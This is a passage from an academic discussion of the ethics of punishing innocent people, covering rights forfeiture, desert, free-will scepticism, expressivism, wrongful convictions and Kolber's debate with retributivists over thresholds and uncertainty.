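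The explanation awkwardly gives Ruth both a right not to go to prison and an enforceable duty to go. Tomlin suggests that her duty may be to let the state infringe her right. Someone who finds this too strange could say that she has no right to refuse but keeps a claim to compensation. Either version explains what is regrettable about punishing Ruth, but both, like Ross's theory, allow officials to punish an innocent person when enough is at stake.

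### Is liability just desert under another name?

A person is liable to a harm if the state wouldn't wrong him by imposing it for a suitable purpose. Critics may suspect that liability is desert under another name. If Sarah loses her right against imprisonment by committing murder, the obvious explanation is that she deserves to lose it. Tadros once suggested that we have less reason to care about offenders' suffering than about other people's, even though it is just as bad. Tomlin replied that this makes sense only if offenders have lost some kind of standing, and that it is hard to explain why they have lost it without appealing to something like desert.

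In *Retributivism*, Mackie distinguished three principles. Negative retributivism forbids punishing the innocent, permissive retributivism allows punishing the guilty, and positive retributivism says that the guilty ought to suffer. He thought that ordinary ideas about individual rights directly support the ban on punishing the innocent but give no reason to punish the guilty. By his classification, a theory of forfeited rights is retributive in the negative and permissive senses. Ryu and Sewell (2025), in *Punishing to Send a Message*, worry that such a broad label would make even Tadros a retributivist, although he thinks the state should punish only to prevent crime.

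People can owe things without deserving to suffer. If my brakes fail through no fault of mine and I wreck your fence, I may owe you a new one, but I don't deserve any pain. Ruth likewise has a duty to go to prison that doesn't come from anything she has done. Liability is therefore not the same as desert, though a murderer may be both liable to punishment and deserving of it.

Retributivists have also argued that our aversion to punishing the innocent makes sense only if we believe that people must not suffer more than they deserve. In *The Doomsday Machine*, Alexander reports this as one of the main arguments for retributivism. Foot's serum case counts against it, because people object to the killing in it even though it isn't a punishment. They can object to the judge's plan on the same ground, that the man has a right to his life and has done nothing to lose it.

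It is harder to explain what the guilty lose without appealing to desert. Alexander asks whether someone who steals a small sum forfeits every right he has. The philosopher Alan Goldman held that an offender loses only the rights he violated, or an equivalent set. But a man who kills in a sudden rage and a man who kills for money have violated the same right, so they would be liable to the same punishment. To treat them differently, a forfeiture theorist has to consider their motives and how blameworthy they were, which looks much like asking what they deserve. The charge that liability is desert renamed therefore has some force against the forfeiture theorist's account of sentencing, but less against her reason for sparing the innocent man, which is that he keeps a right he had from the start.

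### Innocence for people who doubt free will

Some philosophers reject desert because they doubt that anyone has the kind of free will it requires. Gregg Caruso, in *The Public Health-Quarantine Model*, notes that these sceptics can't accept retributivism and that the other common justifications of punishment also face moral objections. Godwin, who also thought that human actions were inevitable, had concluded that the state might make an innocent man suffer whenever his suffering did enough good. Derk Pereboom and Caruso try to avoid this conclusion by comparing prison with quarantine. A state may confine someone with a dangerous infection to protect others, without thinking that he deserves it, and in their view it may confine a dangerous offender for the same reason.

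The philosopher Kelly McCormick objected that if nobody deserves punishment, everyone is innocent. Caruso (2023), in *Preemptive Incapacitation, Victim's Rights, Desert, and Respect for Persons*, answered that "innocent" has another ordinary sense, which doesn't depend on free will. If Fred shot Bertrand, Sally is innocent because she didn't do it. Caruso bases the state's power to confine people on the right of self-defence, which allows it to act only against someone who poses a threat, and only as far as that threat requires. Sally isn't a threat, so the state may not confine her.

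This protects the framed man well. The danger in the mob case comes from the rioters, and the judge can't defend the hostages against a man who isn't threatening them. This holds even if the framing stays secret. Even if the judge picked a violent man who was likely to attack someone next month, self-defence would let the state restrain him only because of the danger he himself posed, and it wouldn't let the judge hang him to satisfy a mob.

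The same reasoning gives weaker protection to a dangerous person who hasn't committed a crime. If danger justifies confinement, the state seems to have no reason to wait until he hurts somebody. Caruso replies that governments would misuse a power to detain such people, and that the necessary screening would be invasive and often wrong. Suppose that 100 people in a population of a million will commit a murder, and a test identifies 90% of them while wrongly identifying 1% of everyone else. The state would detain 90 future murderers and about 10,000 other people. Caruso thinks people who have committed no crime should be presumed harmless, much as defendants are presumed innocent.

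These are good reasons not to set up such a system, but a critic can stipulate a perfect test and honest officials, just as McCloskey stipulated secrecy. Caruso himself accepts an exception for a hypothetical man whom someone has drugged against his will, and who will almost certainly brutally murder at least one person within a week. There is no antidote, and watching him won't be enough. Caruso would allow the state to detain him until the drug wears off, because it has left him unable to respond to reasons. A competent person could still decide not to kill, and Caruso thinks this counts strongly, "perhaps even conclusively", in favour of leaving a competent person free until they commit a crime.

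That distinction is probably not enough to protect the competent man. If the test really is perfect, he won't change his mind, and he will kill his victim just as surely as the drugged man will. Caruso can say that respect for persons still requires the state to give the man a chance to change his mind, but then his protection depends on that respect and not on the right of self-defence alone. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* describes a similar objection by John Lemos to the philosopher Bruce Waller. Lemos argued that a state which punishes people while admitting that they don't deserve it could end up punishing more people who have committed no crime. Waller answered that belief in moral responsibility is itself what leads to the punishment of innocent people.

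A utilitarian could support quarantine for dangerous offenders as a policy, but she couldn't accept Caruso's reason for sparing the framed man, because she thinks the state should restrict whoever it would do the most good to restrict. Caruso denies that his model is purely utilitarian, and says the state may not use people manipulatively even when doing so would make everyone safer overall.

In *Free Will Denial, Punishment, and Original Position Deliberation*, Vilhauer (2024) asks instead what the people the state punishes would agree to. He adapts Rawls's original position, an imaginary situation in which people choose principles for their society without knowing who they will be in it. In Vilhauer's version, they assume that the state will accuse or convict them. He argues that they would still agree to prison for violent criminals if prison were better than life without effective law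 and deterred enough crime to prevent a collapse into that condition. They would also accept a standard of proof low enough to allow the necessary convictions.

The choice depends on who people assume they will be. If they thought they had an equal chance of being each of the six people in Foot's story, they would choose the hanging, which gives them a five in six chance of survival instead of one in six. Someone who knew he would be the framed man would refuse, whether or not the public would discover the fraud. Vilhauer thinks such a man wouldn't prefer death even to lawlessness. But he might accept a short prison sentence on a false charge if it were the only way to prevent a complete breakdown of order, so this theory may also allow officials to frame someone in Ruth's position.

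Vilhauer considers only the interests of the punished because the state harms them intentionally, whereas it merely fails to prevent the harm that criminals do. This reason resembles Foot's distinction between injuring people and failing to aid them, and a utilitarian must reject it. Vilhauer also uses the word "desert". *Persons, punishment, and free will skepticism* argues that everyone deserves, simply as a person, the treatment he would rationally consent to. This kind of desert doesn't depend on what anyone has done, so a murderer has it as much as an innocent man framed for his crime.

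### Punishment as a false statement

Hart explained why the state must not punish someone who has kept the law, but Gardner thinks he never explained why breaking the law is a reason to punish. In Hart's theory, guilt only removes an objection to punishment. Yet Hart also defined punishment as a response to an offence, so a full defence of punishment has to show why a past offence is a reason to make anyone suffer. Gardner suggests starting from the idea that punishment expresses a judgement of guilt, though he adds that the state usually needs strong further reasons to express that judgement so brutally.

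Expressivists build their theory of punishment on this idea. Ryu and Sewell, who offer expressivism as an alternative to the legal scholar Adam Kolber's consequentialism, argue that the state punishes to send a fitting message about a crime. A response is fitting when it suits its object, as fear suits danger. Some expressivists say that wrongdoers deserve censure. Others say that the state must reaffirm the victim's standing or its own commitment to the values the criminal attacked, and these versions need not mention desert.

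The message includes the claim that this person committed the crime. If he didn't, that claim is false, and no benefit can make it true. Ryu and Sewell conclude that punishing an innocent person is never fitting. They compare punishment with blame, which many philosophers think is appropriate only if it represents the person accurately. A utilitarian who hangs an innocent man may regret his suffering, but she should regret a guilty man's equal suffering just as much. An expressivist has a further reason to regret the innocent man's punishment, which is that it conveys a false claim about him.

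Secrecy doesn't weaken this objection. If a frame-up stays hidden, the whole public believes the false message, so the state misrepresents the man more successfully than if people had seen through it. Ryu and Sewell also argue that a high standard of proof makes the state's condemnation more credible, because it makes convictions hard to obtain. A judge who fabricates evidence exploits that credibility.

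But an unfitting act may still be permissible. If a dictator will shoot his guests unless they praise his terrible poem, they should praise it, although the poem doesn't merit praise. Ryu and Sewell accept that unfitting punishment might be permissible in exceptional cases. So their account explains why punishing an innocent person always differs from punishing a guilty one, but it doesn't show that punishing the innocent is always wrong.

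Falsehood also seems to be only part of what is wrong with the hanging. Suppose the innocent man has emigrated for good, and the judge can calm the mob by falsely announcing that he was the murderer. The announcement misrepresents him and ruins his name, but killing him would be much worse. A hanging does condemn him more emphatically, as an expressivist may reply, but the extra emphasis can't account for the loss of his life. Ryu and Sewell mention that expressivists could add a right not to be used to send a condemnatory message. That right could forbid the hanging, at least until the consequences of respecting it became too bad, and it would protect him much as the rights Tomlin describes would.

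A utilitarian can agree that a court which convicts an innocent man says something false about him, but on her theory the falsehood counts against the conviction only if it makes someone worse off. She could instead treat false condemnation as bad in itself and try to minimize it, but she would then have to let an appeal judge frame one innocent person if that would free two others who had been wrongly convicted.

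## Whether theories of desert keep the prohibition absolute, 1980–2026

Ross, Hart and Tomlin all allowed that officials might punish an innocent person in an extreme case. A critic of utilitarianism who relies on desert may hope to keep the prohibition absolute, because the man in the mob case deserves no punishment however many hostages the mob holds. Utilitarians answer that believers in desert support courts that they know will convict innocent people, and that most of these critics would even punish a particular person they knew to be innocent if the alternative were terrible enough.

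### Convicting the innocent by mistake

The philosopher George Schedler made the point about courts in 1980, and Larry Alexander discussed it in a 1983 article on the inadvertent punishment of the innocent. Suppose a country's courts convict 100,000 people a year and 1% of them are innocent. Everyone who votes to keep the courts open knows that about a thousand innocent people will be convicted, though nobody knows which ones they are. A retributivist who votes for the courts therefore seems to accept the suffering of a thousand innocent people in return for the punishment of 99,000 guilty ones, which is the kind of exchange she condemns utilitarians for making.

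The seriousness of the difficulty depends on how she words her prohibition. If she forbids all undeserved punishment, as *What Unconditional Credence in Individual Desert Claims Does Retributivism Require?* does, she condemns all thousand convictions. If she forbids only punishing people whom officials know to be innocent, she can keep the courts, but she needs a separate account of how much risk the state may impose on everyone else.

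One response is to make convictions much harder to obtain. Bagaric and Amarasekara (2000), in *The Errors of Retributivism*, imagine a state that demands proof beyond any possible doubt, admits only direct observations of the crime and convicts nobody who has not confessed. They object that more guilty people would then escape, which is a problem for retributivists who want the guilty punished. A negative retributivist would mind less, since she doesn't think desert requires punishment. Even these rules would not eliminate mistakes, because confessions can be false, like those that helped convict the Birmingham Six.

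Retributivists more often appeal to intention. The doctrine of double effect permits some harmful acts if the agent intends the good effect and only foresees the bad one, and the bad effect is comparatively small. On this view, an honest court intends to punish the guilty and only foresees that it will sometimes punish the innocent by mistake. Bagaric and Amarasekara answer with Jonathan Glover's example of a terrorist who throws a bomb into a crowd as a political protest but would be pleased if nobody died. If the court doesn't intend to punish innocent people, they argue, then the terrorist doesn't intend to kill anyone. They conclude that people are responsible for everything they foresee and choose to bring about, and that courts are justified only because they do more good than harm.

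The example doesn't support so strong a conclusion. We can test whether someone intends a harm by asking whether his plan would fail without it. If the man in the mob case escapes the gallows, the judge's plan has failed, because the mob wanted a hanging. If a jury acquits an innocent defendant, an honest court has done what it set out to do. The terrorist's protest might also succeed without any deaths, so perhaps he doesn't intend them, but his act is still wrong under the doctrine because a protest isn't worth several lives. Duff's *In Defence of One Type of Retributivism* (2000), a reply to Bagaric and Amarasekara, adds that a few hard cases don't stop us from using the distinction where it is clear. Duff also points out that considering consequences doesn't make someone a consequentialist, since consequentialists hold that nothing else ever matters.

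Retributivists might also argue that everyone shares the benefits of having courts. Bagaric and Amarasekara illustrate this with two ways of building a bridge. One will kill two workers who can't be identified in advance, and the other will kill one particular worker whose identity is known. A utilitarian would choose the second. Someone else might prefer the first because each worker would run a small risk in return for his wages and the use of the bridge. Likewise, an innocent prisoner benefited from the courts' protection before they convicted him.

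Bagaric and Amarasekara reply that a benefit an innocent man might have had is no comfort to him in prison. A more damaging reply is that shared benefit would also justify some frame-ups, since people who didn't know which person in Foot's story they would be would choose the hanging. A retributivist who rejects the hanging therefore also needs the distinction about intention.

That distinction may help an individual more than a government. Lee, in *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State*, argues that a state can't escape responsibility for the innocent people who die because of its policies by saying that it only foresaw or allowed their deaths. A high standard of proof frees some murderers, and some of them kill again. If the state must answer for those deaths as well as for its wrongful convictions, it will be responsible for harm to innocent people under any standard it chooses,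 and it has to compare the harms.

*The Coptown Case* makes a similar argument against the philosopher Frances Kamm. She proposed that people have an inviolable status, which everyone would lose if officials were allowed to sacrifice one person's entitlement to protect the entitlements of several others. The paper uses a series of hypothetical cases to argue that anyone who imposes deserved punishment without being certain of the facts has to make trade-offs anyway.

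Desert alone doesn't forbid trade-offs, even when officials are certain who is guilty. Suppose an informer will give evidence against ten murderers only if the prosecutor frames the informer's rival, whom they both know to be innocent. If the aim is for as many people as possible to get what they deserve, the prosecutor should agree, since framing the rival leads to ten deserved punishments and only one undeserved one. A retributivist who thinks the prosecutor should refuse must treat the ban on undeserved punishment as a limit on what he may do, as Nozick treated rights.

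### Bagaric and Amarasekara against Duff

Bagaric and Amarasekara defend hedonistic act utilitarianism, which holds that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. Like Smart, they accept that McCloskey's sheriff should frame the man, and they argue that most people already approve of choices just as bad.

Their main example is conscription. In wartime, states force men to fight, sometimes against hopeless odds, and threaten those who refuse with prison or death. The conscripts have done nothing wrong, and the state picks them for their sex, age and health. The other example is the bombing of Coventry on 14 November 1940. As Bagaric and Amarasekara tell it, Churchill knew from decoded messages that the raid was coming, and he let hundreds of people die so that Germany would not realise that Britain had broken its code. Most historians reject this story and think that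 Churchill expected the bombers to attack London. Bagaric and Amarasekara admit that what people do can't settle what they ought to do, but argue that punishing an innocent person can't be horrible enough to refute a theory if it is no worse than other things we condone.

Neither conscription nor the Churchill legend is much like a frame-up. A general wants his conscripts to come back alive, and even in the legend, Churchill only failed to warn people whom somebody else was bombing. The comparison therefore works best for readers who already agree that it doesn't matter whether officials intend a death or merely foresee it, or whether they cause it or allow it. Conscription does show that many people let the state impose enormous burdens on the innocent when enough is at stake, which is a problem for anyone who believes in an absolute right not to be sacrificed. But conscription, unlike a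 frame-up, doesn't involve the state falsely telling the public that someone is a murderer.

Duff answered that utilitarians do not meet the objection by embracing the conclusion meant to refute them. He called this move "outsmarting" the opponent, a term from *The Philosophical Lexicon*, which makes words out of philosophers' names. Following Hart, he said that even if officials had to punish an innocent person in an extreme situation, they would do that person a serious wrong. A utilitarian can't recognise this wrong, because she thinks pain is the only intrinsic evil. She also has to count the chance of discovery as a reason against the frame-up, although the frame-up is just as unjust if nobody finds out.

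This reply moves the disagreement from what officials should do to why. Duff claimed that believers in desert, unlike utilitarians, understand what is wrong with punishing an innocent person even when they think it necessary. He did not claim that they would always refuse to do it.

Duff also thought that a frame-up differs from an honest mistake in what officials do afterwards. A court trying to do justice can look for its errors, admit them and make amends, whereas a utilitarian who has framed someone presumably has to keep it quiet. Real states often fail this test, as they did in the cases of the Birmingham Six and Elvis Brooks. Officials who don't want to find innocent prisoners can't so easily say that they are only making mistakes. Duff could accept this, since he thought existing penal systems were radically imperfect and allowed that his own theory might not justify punishment in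 present conditions.

He also complained that Bagaric and Amarasekara ignored a newer objection about the guilty. The objection is that a state that punishes purely to deter fails to respect offenders, and everyone else it threatens, as responsible people. This would apply even if no official ever punished an innocent person.

### Kolber's dilemma

In *Punishment for the Greater Good* (2024), Adam Kolber argues that cases like the sheriff's may embarrass retributivists more than consequentialists. He defends "pure consequentialism", the view that the state should produce the best consequences and that deserved punishment has no value for its own sake. He argues against "standard retributivism", which holds that deserved punishment is good in itself and that the state must never knowingly punish anyone more than he deserves. Wallace-Wolf (2025), in a review also titled *Punishment for the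 Greater Good*, notes that many people who reject consequentialism don't accept all of standard retributivism. Kolber also argues only that consequentialism is better at justifying imprisonment here and now, not that it is the true theory of morality.

Kolber explains the intuition against punishing the innocent much as Hare did, as a decision shortcut that is useful when people can't be sure what will happen. Sunstein, in *Is Deontology a Heuristic*, considers a similar explanation of non-consequentialist morality in general, and observes that attempts to get people to think about punishment in terms of consequences have had little success. That might mean that the shortcut is stubborn, or that people have understood the question and think that consequences aren't all that matters. *Moral Innocence and the Criminal Law* (2020) offers another debunking explanation, suggesting that the supposed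 ban on using criminal law against the innocent appeals to us partly because we confuse several different ideas. Ryu and Sewell reply to Kolber that calling the intuition a shortcut doesn't answer the original objection, since he still accepts punishing innocent people when the consequences are good enough.

Kolber then presents retributivists with a dilemma. If their prohibition is absolute, they must allow any catastrophe rather than punish one innocent person. Cook (2017), in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, calls this perhaps the most common and forceful criticism of absolutist theories, and notes that some deontologists accept the implication. If the prohibition isn't absolute, it stops applying when the stakes are high enough, and Kolber thinks retributivists can't say how high that is.

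Threshold deontology accepts that the prohibition gives way. Suppose the threshold for killing an innocent person is 1,000 lives. A judge who could save $n$ people by hanging one may do so only if

$$n \ge 1{,}000.$$

A judge with this threshold won't frame an innocent person to appease the mob in Foot's example or in McCloskey's. She also won't frame one innocent person to save two others from wrongful hanging, though the appeal judge who counts wrongful punishment as a worse outcome would.

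But under her threshold, as under Hooker's exception for disasters, whether the man hangs can depend on one hostage more or less. She also has to decide whether injuries and burnt houses count towards the total, and how far the threshold drops when the innocent person faces a month in prison instead of death. Kolber says that both sides would punish the innocent to avoid a bad enough result and are "just haggling over the price". Cahill had criticised both the absolutist and threshold versions of retributivism in 2007.

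Ryberg's *Mass Atrocities, Retributivism, and the Threshold Challenge* (2010) discusses a similar challenge in international criminal justice. Prosecuting a warlord might prolong a war, and a retributivist who would drop the charges to save enough lives has to say how many are enough. Ryberg found it very hard to imagine a principled way for retributivists to answer.

The threshold matters a great deal to the man in the mob case, because if it is a thousand lives, he survives whenever the mob threatens fewer people than that. An arbitrary line also need not be a bad one. A country must set some voting age, and setting it a day lower would work as well, but that doesn't justify letting small children vote. Kolber's objection is harder to answer when retributivists disagree widely about the threshold. If one sets it at 50 lives and another at a million, they disagree about nearly every emergency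 a judge might face, and neither has an obvious way to show that the other is wrong.

Consequentialists have to make some unexplained choices too. Wallace-Wolf mentions laws against opioid abuse, which may save lives but also put people in prison. Suppose such a law prevents ten deaths a year at the cost of 400 years of imprisonment. It is worth having if a life matters more than 40 years in prison, and we cannot measure whether it does. Wallace-Wolf thinks both theories depend on intuition here. But a threshold deontologist must make these comparisons and also set a threshold, so she has more to explain.

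Ryu and Sewell don't try to say where the threshold lies. Citing a newer paper by Ryberg, "Consequentialism, Threshold Retributivism, and Moral Intuitions", they mention that a retributivist could instead concede that the threshold is arbitrary and argue that pure consequentialism has worse problems. This would be a fair reply to Kolber, who only compares the two theories. A judge whose threshold is in the wrong place will make mistakes in the cases between it and the right one. If it is wrong to hang an innocent man to save two people, a judge with no threshold will make mistakes in every case from two people saved up to the right threshold.

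Kolber had earlier suggested a different way to understand thresholds. The appendix to Kolber (2018), in *Punishment and Moral Risk*, treats threshold deontology as a "portfolio" of beliefs, held by someone who has some confidence in more than one moral theory. To see how this could produce a threshold, suppose a judge is 10% confident that act utilitarianism is true. She is 90% confident in a theory on which framing an innocent man is as bad as 100 deaths, however many people it saves. If she weighs each theory by her confidence in it, she should frame him only when

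$$0.1(n-1) > 0.9 \times 100,$$

which means that the mob must threaten more than 901 people. A judge with other doubts would get another number, which may be why thresholds are so hard to agree on. However, the calculation works only if the wrong has a finite size. If the second theory forbids framing absolutely, no number of hostages is enough, and even 1% confidence in it would settle every case. The threshold also depends on the judge's state of mind, whereas most threshold deontologists think that they are describing what the innocent man is owed.

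### Whether regret restores the difference

Ryu and Sewell argue that threshold retributivists keep one advantage over Kolber wherever the threshold lies. Like Tomlin, they say that punishing an innocent person, even to prevent a disaster, overrides a right that a guilty person lacks. For a pure consequentialist, as for Bentham, equal suffering needs the same justification whoever bears it. Punishing a murderer will usually do more good and less indirect harm than punishing an innocent person, but one can stipulate a case without that difference.

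This equal treatment can also make it hard to justify punishing the guilty. Ryu and Sewell imagine a country that punishes about 100,000 people a year and must decide whether to punish Ava, who hired a hit man. Letting her off would probably not lead anyone else to commit a crime, especially if few people heard about it or the state explained that it was a rare pardon. Kolber would then have to justify her sentence by the crimes it would stop her from committing. Ryu and Sewell think he couldn't justify imprisoning people this way for anything less serious than kidnapping. He might answer that small effects add up. If 100,000 punishments prevent 200,000 crimes, each prevents two on average, though adding or removing a single punishment may make a much smaller difference.

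Kolber answers the charge of equal treatment by saying that consequentialists can have "residual regrets and concerns" about punishing an innocent person. They can do the best thing available and still wish that something better had been possible. Ryu and Sewell reply that a consequentialist has the same reason to regret a murderer's pain.

They are right about regret for suffering. Kolber could add that officials *should* feel worse about punishing the innocent, because officials who feel this way are more careful. But on his theory the innocent man has lost no more than the murderer, so the extra regret would be useful even though officials had nothing more to regret.

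He could give a better reply. He leaves mostly open what makes a consequence good or bad, so he could adjust the badness of suffering for desert, as Feldman did. That would give officials something more to regret, but it would weaken one of his main arguments against retributivism, which depends on there being no basic difference between punishing the guilty and punishing the innocent.

### Too uncertain to punish

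That argument concerns how sure officials must be before they punish. Many retributivists think that punishing an innocent person is much worse than letting a guilty one go, and so want courts to convict only when guilt is beyond reasonable doubt, a standard that some people put at 90% to 95%. Kolber asks why they apply it only to the question of whether the defendant did what the prosecution alleges. The defendant deserves the sentence only if people have free will, punishment is an appropriate response to wrongdoing, this act was really wrong, the sentence is proportionate, and so on. If there are nine such conditions, and a judge is 95% sure of each one assuming that the others hold, her confidence that all nine hold is

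$$0.95^9 \approx 0.63.$$

She is therefore only 63% sure that the defendant deserves the punishment. To be 90% sure, she would need to be almost 99% sure of each condition. A retributivist who wants to be this careful about punishing the innocent must either punish no one or explain why doubts about free will matter less than doubts about fingerprint evidence.

Kolber thinks a pure consequentialist avoids this problem because she sees the risk of punishing wrongly as balanced by the risk of failing to punish. If she counted undeserved suffering as worse, doubts about free will would give her, like the retributivist, a reason not to punish. Large enough benefits could still outweigh that reason, but she would lose the balance that made her position look easier than the retributivist's.

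Ryu and Sewell reply that the state has a duty to censure wrongs, so failing to punish a guilty person is also a serious failure. Officials could never carry out this duty if they first had to settle the problem of free will beyond reasonable doubt. Ryu and Sewell therefore accept that the difference in seriousness between punishing the innocent and failing to punish the guilty is smaller than many retributivists suppose, but they insist that innocent people have a right that the guilty lack. Kolber also concedes that his theory gives no deep reason to demand proof beyond reasonable doubt, and at most a reason not to abandon that standard quickly, since doing so might disrupt the legal system. Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) accepts Kolber's main criticisms of standard retributivism but argues that pure consequentialism has similar trouble with uncertainty and with ordinary moral intuitions.

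A retributivist could also accept the calculation and conclude that the state should stop punishing people. Kolber thinks this would be ideal, but that punishment does too much good to abolish yet. A retributivist who absolutely forbids all undeserved punishment, including honest mistakes, can't appeal to that good, so she has to abolish punishment now, whatever crimes follow.
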